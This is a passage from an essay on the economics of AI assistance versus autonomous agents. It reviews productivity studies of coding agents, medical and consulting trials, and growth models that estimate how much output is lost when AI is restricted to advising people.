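There are good reasons to doubt these reported gains. Respondents answered questions about the past from memory, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public results of the AI-assisted work for only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

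METR (2026) estimated time savings from work records rather than from people's own reports. It used 5,305 records of seven staff members using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, AI made the seven people 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. The researcher regards these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true gain in productivity was much smaller. Running several agents at once may explain some of the higher figures, in which case part of the gain came from moving towards autonomy.

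Some researchers have tried to estimate the effect on a whole company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this figure that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree.

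METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figures also combine work where an engineer reads every change with work that an agent does alone for hours, so we can't tell from them which gained more.

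### Do people pass on what the model can do?

A better model adds nothing if a person ignores its better answer or replaces it with a worse one. To detect this, researchers need to compare people alone, people with a model, and the model alone.

Merali compared people using AI with the models working alone on the analytical tasks. People using AI averaged about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they used. People without AI averaged 3.52, and the weakest models alone scored between 3.3 and 3.7, so people using those models did better than either. The strongest models alone scored between 5 and 6 or more, so the people who used them made the work worse.

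Merali suggests that people stop improving their work once it seems good enough, but the pay makes this doubtful. A grade of 5 doubled a participant's earnings, and the best models' own answers usually reached it. Many participants could have earned more, in less time, by handing in the model's answer unchanged. Perhaps they could not recognise work better than their own, or felt that they had to contribute something. Some may also have given the model only part of the task, whereas the models working alone received all of it.

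Early medical trials found a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only the usual reference sources had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

The loss was much greater when the users had no medical training. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenario directly. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used other sources of their choice.

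*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older AI systems, and many asked people to choose between a few options, so the average may not apply to writing a report with a current model. But if the pattern holds, people would add less as models improve. Once a model is better than its user at a task, further upgrades would improve its unaided work more than the work its user does with its help.

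### Lack of time, poor questions and misplaced trust

None of these results shows that people ran out of time, which is the only finding that would support the argument about human pace. People can also waste a model's ability by asking the wrong question, believing a wrong answer, or rejecting a correct one.

A 2023 experiment with Boston Consulting Group separates these causes fairly well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes how 758 of the firm's consultants worked with or without GPT-4, then the strongest model available. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, finished them 25.1% faster, and did better work. The researchers also chose a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong.

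| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and advice on how to use it | 60% | 26 minutes |

The consultants with AI took less time than the others and made more mistakes. They could have spent seven more minutes checking GPT-4's reasoning and still finished as soon as their colleagues without AI. So they trusted it too much, and the advice on writing good requests did not help. Graders also found the AI-assisted answers more coherent, although fewer were correct, which suggests a manager reading them might have trusted them too.

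Merali's participants seem to have made the opposite mistake and changed answers that were already good. However good a model's answers become, people who rewrite all of them will benefit much less than people who accept them, who get the full benefit of any gain in accuracy. A newer model might well solve the problem that GPT-4 got wrong.

Poor questions explain much of the result in Bean and colleagues' trial. Participants often left out symptoms the models needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but participants did not always pick it out from the other suggestions. Missing information also mattered in GDPval, where GPT-5's work got worse after Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

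But poor questions harm autonomous use as well. In the medical trials, the model working alone received a complete case description written by somebody else. A patient who forgets to mention a stiff neck to a chatbot could just as easily forget to tell an autonomous medical system. These comparisons therefore exaggerate what a person would gain by leaving the model to work alone. A better model could also ask about the neck in either mode, so people who ask poor questions may gain a lot from future upgrades.

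Misplaced trust is a stronger reason to expect autonomous systems to gain more. If people keep spoiling good answers, AI working alone will improve with each model while people working with an assistant will not, even if they have all the time they need. This supports the conclusion of the argument about unequal gains, but the reason is human error, which Gwern found came to matter more in advanced chess as the programs improved.

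But trust can change quickly, unlike reading speed. Merali's participants could have raised their grades by accepting more of what the best models wrote, and this would still have been human-paced assistance if they had read each answer first. They would have needed to know which answers to trust, which they might have learned from a record of the model's past results on similar tasks. People who work with the same assistant every day have more chance to learn this than people who use one for an afternoon in an experiment.

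### More ideas than scientists can test

Even people who ask good questions and trust the right answers can run short of time. Anthropic points out that as AI speeds up some tasks, others may become bottlenecks. Research is a plausible example, because a model can suggest experiments much faster than anyone can run them.

Suppose AI helps a biologist think of ten promising experiments a month instead of four, but she can run only three. A better model that helps her think of twenty will not increase the number she runs.

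An autonomous system would have an advantage here only if the delay comes from her reading, planning or analysis. If she is waiting for cells to grow, the system would have to wait too.

A longer list of hypotheses can be valuable even if the biologist never tests most of them. She still runs three experiments a month, but she can now choose them from twenty ideas instead of four. How much she gains depends on how well she or the model can tell which ideas are best before testing them.

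## What has happened in software, where both uses are common?

Software companies can run into the biologist's problem too, because AI can write code faster than people can review it. They are also a good place to compare assistants with agents, because many programmers use both and their records show how far each piece of work got. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used such records to follow more than 100,000 developers as they took up new AI tools. The developers wrote far more code than before but released only a little more software.

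### Three kinds of coding tool

Demirer, who also worked on the theory of chains, and his colleagues compared three kinds of coding tool, each leaving less to the person than the last. Autocomplete suggests the next bit of code while a developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects it. A supervised agent, such as Claude Code, edits many files and runs tests while the developer watches and approves its changes. An unattended agent, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, works through a task alone and returns a finished set of changes. Autocomplete is human-paced assistance. Unattended agents are autonomous until they finish, but then their work has to wait for a person.

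All the developers used GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A developer saves a group of related changes as a *commit*, then opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review one or more commits. If they approve, someone merges the changes into the project. From time to time, the project's owners package the code as a *release* for users.

People often take up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active at the same time of year, one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers in the adopter's own year might have been using AI without any public sign of it. They then compared how much each developer's weekly output changed from its previous average.

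To check whether the gain came from developers adopting tools during busy periods, the researchers repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. Developers who bought a paid GitHub subscription showed no lasting gain, and those who took up Docker, a program for packaging software, ended up making 23% more commits. Supervised agents raised commits by 109%, so busy periods can't explain most of that increase.

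The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of what developers produced before.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
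| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

More autonomous tools raised activity further, but the last step towards autonomy added less than the one before it. Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% with autocomplete and supervised agents, and 180% with unattended agents as well. Pull requests are an exception, since unattended agents added slightly more of them than supervised agents did. But unattended agents open pull requests automatically, and the count includes those that nobody accepts.

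For all three kinds of tool, most of the gain in commits did not carry through to finished software. Demirer and colleagues summarize the gains as 180% more commits, about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The 30% excludes unattended agents, which cannot release software themselves, so it should be compared with the 140% gain in commits from the other two kinds of tool. If unattended agents helped people release more, that help would be hard to separate from the effect of supervised agents.

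These figures average each person's percentage gain, so occasional programmers count as much as full-time ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by 11%. The difference matters here because the least active developers gained most. Among the most active quarter, autocomplete raised commits by 21%, supervised agents by 62% and unattended agents by 7%.

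### Why more code does not mean as much more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the *weak-link* idea, which they take from the economists Michael Kremer and Charles Jones. When every stage of production depends on the others, the least productive stage limits total output. For example, a team with ten times as much code still needs someone to decide which changes belong in the product.

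In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with new effort, such as reviewing the code or fitting it into the project. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, while effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

*G* = (*θA*^ρ + 1 − *θ*)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *θ* measures how much a stage's output depends on what it receives. When *θ* is 0.75, a 1% increase in what the stage receives raises its output by about 0.75%. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. When *σ* is below 1, plenty of code cannot make up for a shortage of review.

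Their best estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, so the formula becomes

*G* = (*θ*/*A*³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3).

As *A* grows without limit, *θ*/*A*³ approaches zero and *G* approaches (1 − *θ*)^(−1/3). If *θ* is 0.5, that limit is 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. Demirer and colleagues estimate *θ* at 0.75, which makes the maximum increase 59%.

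The gain shrinks again at every later stage. The next table applies the formula repeatedly, first to the 228% increase in code from autocomplete and then to unlimited code.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
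| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

If the model is right, autocomplete had already provided nearly all the benefit that faster typing could bring. A tool that only wrote more code, however well it did so, would hardly increase releases further.

A tool that helps later in the process loses less of its gain, because fewer human stages follow. By the same estimates, doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8%, while doubling the number of useful pull requests raises them by 25%. A 20% increase in pull requests would raise releases about as much as unlimited code would.

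The extra code from supervised agents should by itself have raised pull requests by about 20% and releases by 9%, but they rose by 65% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for the person who approves them. They expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

The estimates behind these figures are rough. Demirer and colleagues chose *θ* and σ to fit the five measured gains for autocomplete, so the good match in the table is not independent evidence for the model. They do not claim to have found the true production process. The limit is also very sensitive to σ. With *θ* at 0.5, the limit rises from 26% to 100% if σ is 0.5 and to 700% if σ is 0.75, and there is no limit once σ reaches 1.

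The model probably also makes the human limit too tight, because it assumes that people put the same effort into later stages as before. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

Still, the model shows how human work common to both uses could hide a large difference between assistants and agents. Suppose a better AI model doubles the pull requests from one firm's agents and adds 20% to the pull requests from another firm's developers, who use assistants. If people do all the remaining work in both firms, releases rise by 25% in the firm with agents and 9% in the firm with assistants. The agents' percentage gain is five times as large in pull requests, but less than three times as large in releases.

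### Other reasons why releases might lag

Some of the shrinkage may come from how Demirer and colleagues count releases. For each developer, they count the projects the person recently worked on that had at least one release that week. If a team still publishes one version a month but puts three times as many improvements into each, this measure would show no gain. "Projects worked on" has the same weakness, since a developer might do twice as much on one project without starting another.

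A release also usually depends on the whole team. If one developer in a team of ten doubles her output with an AI tool, the team's output rises by perhaps a tenth. We would therefore expect her commits to rise much more than the team's releases, even if nobody had to wait for a review. The evidence on releases also comes from a minority of developers, because the comparison includes only people whose projects had already had releases. Only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters qualified.

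App store releases are another measure of finished software. New iPhone apps numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Releases on Google's Android store had been falling for years but then partly recovered. So a lot more software did reach the public, though Demirer and colleagues can't be sure how much of the increase AI caused.

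Total use of new apps did not rise. In all three stores, the total number of ratings or downloads that new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to discover and try new apps than before.

If users' attention is the limit, it limits autonomous systems as much as assistants. An app that an agent designs, writes and publishes without human help still needs someone to want it. But app stores don't include the software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't have to compete for the public's attention.

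### Better models or better tools?

These results don't show how much each kind of tool gained from a better model, because the tools, the models and the users all changed together. The autocomplete in the study ran on a model from 2022 and the agents on models from 2025, so the rise from 40% to 140% combines three years of model progress with a move towards autonomy. The autocomplete users also made more commits before they adopted the tools, about 18 a week compared with about six for the agent users.

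Even among supervised agents, the gain in commits ranged from 43% for GitHub's agent to 199% for Claude Code. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether Claude Code was a better tool or attracted people who would have gained more from any tool.

The split between supervised and unattended agents is also less reliable than the combined total. Agents wrote no commits before a developer adopted them, so every commit by an unattended agent counts as a gain. If the developer would otherwise have written that code, the missing commits count as a loss for supervised agents, making them look less useful than they are.

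One comparison in the study comes much closer to showing the effect of a better model, because it follows the same group of people as the model changes. They all took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gain in commits declined and then levelled off while Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the newest models, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the period studied, had no such rise.

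So people who supervise an agent can gain a good deal from a better model, which is evidence against the ceiling reading for supervised use. But Claude Code can also work alone for long stretches, and the study does not separate its commits from the developer's own. Some developers may have trusted Opus 4.5 enough to leave it alone for longer, in which case part of the gain came from more autonomous use.

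There is no matching comparison for unattended agents. Their contribution, measured against a developer's earlier commits, fell from 44% in weeks 11 to 20 to 34% in weeks 21 to 30, while the gain from supervised agents rose from 90% to 109%. This is weak evidence against the idea that autonomous systems gain more from better models, because the tools ran on different models and the novelty of unattended agents may have been wearing off. The agents are also now a year old.

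Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and supplied some of the data. The results don't obviously favor Microsoft, since its own supervised agent had the smallest effect on commits.

### When a project already uses AI

An agent may help a team less if the team already uses an AI assistant. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied what happened to open-source projects after an agent opened its first pull request in them. They found no sign of earlier AI tools in 401 of the projects, while developers in another 117 had already used code editors with built-in AI. They compared both groups with similar projects that had not adopted agents.

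| Average change after agents arrived | No earlier AI tool | AI editor already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (could be chance) |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +18% | +19% (could be chance) |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents speed up a project mainly when they are its first AI tool. In projects that already used AI editors, commits rose for a couple of months after the agents arrived and then fell back. If this is right, moving from assistants to autonomous agents added little speed, at least with the agents of 2025.

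But the two groups were very different. Projects with AI editors were much more popular, with a median of 423 GitHub stars compared with 68, and they handled many more pull requests. Large, busy projects may be slower to accept anyone's changes, whatever tools they used before. This would fit METR's first trial, in which experienced developers working on their own projects took longer with AI. The estimate for the 117 projects is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 14% fewer commits to 23% more, so a useful gain is still possible.

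The rise in complexity is more worrying because it lasted. Complexity here is a score for how hard code is to follow, which adds points for features such as conditions nested inside other conditions. In projects with no earlier AI tool, complexity was about 21% higher in the month agents arrived and about 49% higher five months later. The researchers adjusted for project size, so the increase is not just a result of having more code.

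Part of the increase may have other causes. In the projects with AI editors, complexity was already unusually high two months before the agents arrived, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their comparison.

If agents do make code harder to follow, counting commits overstates their value, because someone will have to understand that code later. Complicated code might also slow human-paced assistance more than autonomous work, because a person needs longer to review changes to it, while a better model might read it without difficulty. Agents could then slow down assisted work in the same projects where they work well themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a better model could also write simpler code or simplify what earlier models wrote.

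### What companies got for the extra code

Open-source projects often have no deadlines or customers, so companies might turn more of their extra code into useful software than those projects do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this with data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. The August 2026 version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that the timing depended mostly on how long each firm takes to approve new software.

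| Change after the firm adopted the tool | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | no clear change | no clear change |

Agents increased the amount of code much more than assistants did, but Chen and Stratton could not detect an increase in finished work from either. They measured finished work by the tasks that firms closed in Jira, a tracking program. A firm closes a task when the code is in use, so closed tasks measure output better than a count of releases does. Their results do not rule out a gain of up to 12% from agents.

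Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown once engineers had agents. If tasks had grown, the number completed would understate the gain. They also found no clear effect on employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff.

The gains in code are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone in a firm that had adopted a tool, including people who rarely used it. If half the engineers in a firm double their output and the rest produce the same amount as before, the firm's gain is 50%.

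For agents, Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. This is some of the most direct evidence that the need for checking makes human speed a limit again. Reviewers had not only more code to check but also more to correct in each change, and a better model could reduce the correcting by making fewer mistakes.

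Review may not explain everything. Jellyfish, in its account of an earlier version of the research, suggests that many companies use AI for low-risk work, such as old lists of minor bugs, and that engineers spend the time they save on testing and tidying up. Neither kind of work would produce many new features, even if reviews were instant.

Chen and Stratton updated their paper on 14 November 2026. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the new version covers 445 million recorded events, up from about 300 million, and runs to August 2026. Woodruff had argued that AI produces code faster than developers can read it, and writes that the new figures support that view. The added months matter because agents improved so much during them. However, the paper still compares firms before and after they adopted a type of tool, not before and after a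 new model.

None of these studies subtracts the cost of computing from the gains. In a large company, that cost can run into millions of dollars a year, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

Reviewers at some companies now deal mostly with code that no person wrote. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, quotes Google's chief executive as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. In late 2024, the share was just over a quarter. The payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week in which agents called Minions wrote all the code. That figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

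Managers can make careful code review less likely. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the technology chief of a business-software firm told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A team could meet such a target by writing better software faster, but also by splitting each change in two or approving changes after a quick glance.

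Companies could instead move people to where the work piles up. *AI boosts worker productivity*, by Eastwood, reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and put more effort into merging, releasing and maintaining software. This would raise the limit for both assistants and agents, but a company can do it only until it runs out of people who know the code well enough to judge it.

AI can also help the reviewers, and the weak-link model suggests that this help becomes more valuable as agents write more. Suppose an AI assistant makes people 50% more productive at the stage after a pull request. The assistant raises that stage's output by only 7% if the number of pull requests has not changed, but by 27% if agents have already doubled that number, because more work is waiting for review. When one new model improves both the agents and the reviewers' assistant, each therefore makes the other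 more useful, which a comparison that treats the two uses as rivals would miss.

An AI assistant for code reviewers has to be accurate to save them time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects online posts, including one in which, according to its title, 17 of 18 findings from a team of AI reviewers were false. At five minutes per finding, an engineer would spend an hour and a half to learn about one real problem. One post is weak evidence of how AI reviewers usually perform, and better models should raise fewer false alarms. But the example shows why adding reviewing agents can use up human time instead of saving it.

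Agents could also approve changes without a person, which would remove the delay. But as with contracts, the reviewing agent may share the writing agent's misunderstandings. Automatic tests would still catch a program that crashes, but not one that runs without errors and does something the customer didn't want.

A company can set different rules for different parts of its code. It could let an agent approve a spelling correction on a help page, which anyone can reverse in a minute, and still require an engineer to read every change to the system that takes customers' payments. As the models improve, it could let agents approve more kinds of change, and its engineers would have more time for the rest.

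## How much would an economy limited to assistance give up?

A software company with slow code review loses some of what its agents could add. A country that allowed AI only to assist people would face a similar loss across its whole economy. Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate that loss in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, by comparing two imaginary economies. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI can also do their jobs, and by 2045 the economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's.

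### How the RAND model works

Tool World's yearly output is

*Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*ₕ)^(1 − α).

Agent World's is

*Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L*ₕ + *ωL*ₐ))^(1 − α).

- *Y* is output, or GDP.
- *K* is physical capital, such as machines and buildings.
- *A* is technology, meaning the stock of ideas that make each worker more productive.
- *L*ₕ is the number of human workers.
- *L*ₐ is the number of AI agents.
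- *ω* is the number of human workers whose output one agent can match, from 1 to 10.
- *α* measures how much output depends on capital. Sytsma sets it at 0.35, so 1% more capital adds about 0.35% to output.

If Agent World had one agent for every human worker, and each agent did as much work as a person, its labour would double. Output would rise by 57% immediately, and would double once capital had doubled too.

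Technology, *A*, has the same effect in the formula, so Tool World would gain just as much if better tools doubled it. The first equation therefore doesn't limit how much assistance can add, and Tool World grows slowly because *A* grows slowly.

*A* grows through research, and new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate. Once *A* has quadrupled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes about twice as many researchers. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each counts as 1 to 20 people.

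The number of agents is *L*ₐ = *χK*꜀, where *K*꜀ is the stock of computing hardware and *χ* is the number of agents each unit can run. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on hardware each year, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also raise *χ*, to represent agents that copy and improve themselves. More agents produce more output, which pays for more hardware, which runs more agents. Tool World has no such loop because spending more can't increase the number of people.

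### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, choosing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges.

| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median difference of 2.6 points. After 20 years, a steady difference of 3.8 points would make Agent World about 2.1 times as large as Tool World, and a difference of 2.6 points would make it about 1.65 times as large. The figure of 3.6 times overstates the typical gap because a few runs with explosive growth pulled up the average. In a typical run, Tool World gave up about 40% of the output it could have had in 2045.

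The size of the gap depended most on *χ*, the amount of computing an agent needs. Sytsma assumes this is between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days, where one petaFLOP-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. But the report estimates that a human brain uses only about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day in a working day. If agents came close to that efficiency, Agent World could pull much further ahead.

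Growth was fastest in runs where agents made up more than 90% of researchers. By 2045, those economies were growing at least 15 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, though another part of the report gives the difference as 25 or 30 points. Where agents were less than a quarter of researchers, the gain was small. Sytsma concludes that an economy that only partly adopts agents may get only a fraction of the benefits.

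The arithmetic of shares helps explain this threshold. There is one agent for every nine people when agents are 10% of researchers, one for each person at 50%, and nine for each person at 90%. Going from 50% to 90% adds nine times as many agents per person as going from 10% to 50%. The runs above 90% also tended to have cheaper or more capable agents, which would raise growth in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of a country replacing more of its researchers.

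In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster, by about 0.1 points a year. Agents in these runs were few and not very productive. In Sytsma's formula for research, AI tools also help human researchers in Tool World but not in Agent World. A real economy with a few weak agents would surely keep using its tools, so these runs are poor evidence that limiting AI to assistance could produce faster growth.

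Sytsma also calculates that the safety benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the output lost up to 2045. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives less weight to the few runs with enormous growth. Avoiding a catastrophe could easily be worth more than either amount. But if the gap lasts beyond 2045, the benefits would have to be larger, between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP in one extension.

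### What the model takes for granted

Sytsma writes that Agent World's lead is unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as limited by human population growth. The simulations therefore estimate how much this limit would matter if it existed, but they are not evidence that it exists.

The model also leaves out much of what assistants do. In the model, tools help only researchers, so a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast adds nothing directly to output. And each run keeps the benefit of tools fixed until 2045, so assistants never improve as the underlying models do. If better assistants raised every worker's productivity by an extra 1% a year, Tool World's growth would rise by 0.65 to 1 percentage point, closing at least a quarter of the median gap.

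Sytsma's assumptions about agents, on the other hand, are generous. Each agent is at least as productive as an average worker, does nothing harmful, and needs nobody to check its work. People who lose their jobs to agents move smoothly into other work or leisure, with no unemployment or political backlash. Sytsma acknowledges these simplifications and describes the two worlds as extremes, with reality likely to fall between them.

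The assumption that agents are perfect substitutes for people may matter most. Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and that an economy starts with one agent per person, each contributing equally. Even an unlimited number of agents could at most double the economy's effective labour, because each extra agent would be less useful without more people. Sytsma notes that the human workforce would then limit Agent World too.

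### When AI may only advise

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare the two uses more evenly by working out what happens when the same AI system can work alone and when it can only give advice.

In their model, each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of problems they can solve. Workers take on problems and ask a more knowledgeable "solver" for help when they get stuck. Each request takes some of the solver's time. The most knowledgeable people therefore spend their time on the hard problems others bring them, as a senior partner in a law firm might.

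In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can take on problems alone, work under a human solver, or advise a human worker, while an advice-only agent can do nothing until a person asks for help. They assume there is more computing power than people can use, so some of it sits idle in the advice-only economy. In the autonomous economy, agents use that idle computing power to solve problems on their own, so total output is always higher.

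Idle computing also makes advice free in an economy limited to assistance. Where AI agents can work autonomously, a worker who wants an agent's advice has to pay at least what the agent would have earned on its own.

Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with one AI that can solve 42.5% of problems and another that can solve 85%. The table applies their formulas to both AIs and gives output in solved problems per person. As in their illustrations, people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a request for help takes half as long as a problem. The table also assumes enough computing power to run 2.5 agents per person.

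| | Output | Average pay | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Advice only, weaker AI | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice only, stronger AI | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Autonomous, weaker AI | 1.82 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous, stronger AI | 2.84 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 2.00 |

In this example, the better AI raises output per person by 0.17 (25%) if it can only advise and by 1.02 (56%) if it can work alone. Autonomy gains more in both absolute and percentage terms, but assistance does not hit a ceiling here, because the advice-only economy also gains a good deal.

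The upgrade raises average pay by a quarter with advice-only AI but lowers it slightly with autonomous AI. Pay falls in the autonomous case even though output rises by more than half, because the owners of the computing power receive more than the entire increase in output. A country that chose advice-only AI here would give up most of its possible output, but its people would earn more from their work.

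The least knowledgeable people do best when AI can only advise, because they get free help and don't have to compete with it for work. Weak autonomous AI leaves them worse off than no AI, because the best human solvers stop helping them and supervise agents instead. The most knowledgeable people do best with autonomous AI, which gives them a supply of cheap workers to direct. Each group's preferred type of AI is the same throughout the model, not just in this example.

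This fits Merali's finding that less skilled translators gained most from an AI assistant, and suggests that experiments with assistants are a poor guide to who would gain from agents. Ide and Talamàs point to evidence that after ChatGPT came out, employers advertised fewer office jobs that needed little knowledge and more that needed a lot, as their model predicts for weak autonomous AI.

The difference in output depends heavily on the amount of computing. With half as much, the upgrade would add 0.48 to output in the autonomous economy instead of 1.02, while the advice-only economy would gain the same as before. The model also leaves out the main reasons a firm might keep people involved, because it includes no cost of checking and no harm from failed attempts.

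Nor do problems ever run out. In an extension where they do, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

### When some work still needs people

In both models, agents can produce more without extra help from people. Some growth theorists doubt that a real economy could do this for long. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in 2019 that the tasks AI cannot do might hold back growth even when AI does nearly everything else. They also found that growth could explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

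Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, quantify this argument and apply the weak-link idea to the whole economy. In their model, a machine can completely replace a person at a given task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

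(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

At 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by just under a fifth. That seems small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be about 48%.

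The same formula can roughly compare assistance with autonomy. Suppose assistance leaves people with tasks that now make up 30% of GDP, because someone has to read and decide, while autonomy leaves them with 10%. If AI did everything else without limit, the autonomous economy would be 1.6 times as large as the assisted one at an elasticity of 0.3, and three times as large at 0.5. If autonomy left no essential work for people, there would be no limit to how many times larger it could be. So the output given up by keeping people in charge of decisions depends on how much other work would still need them.

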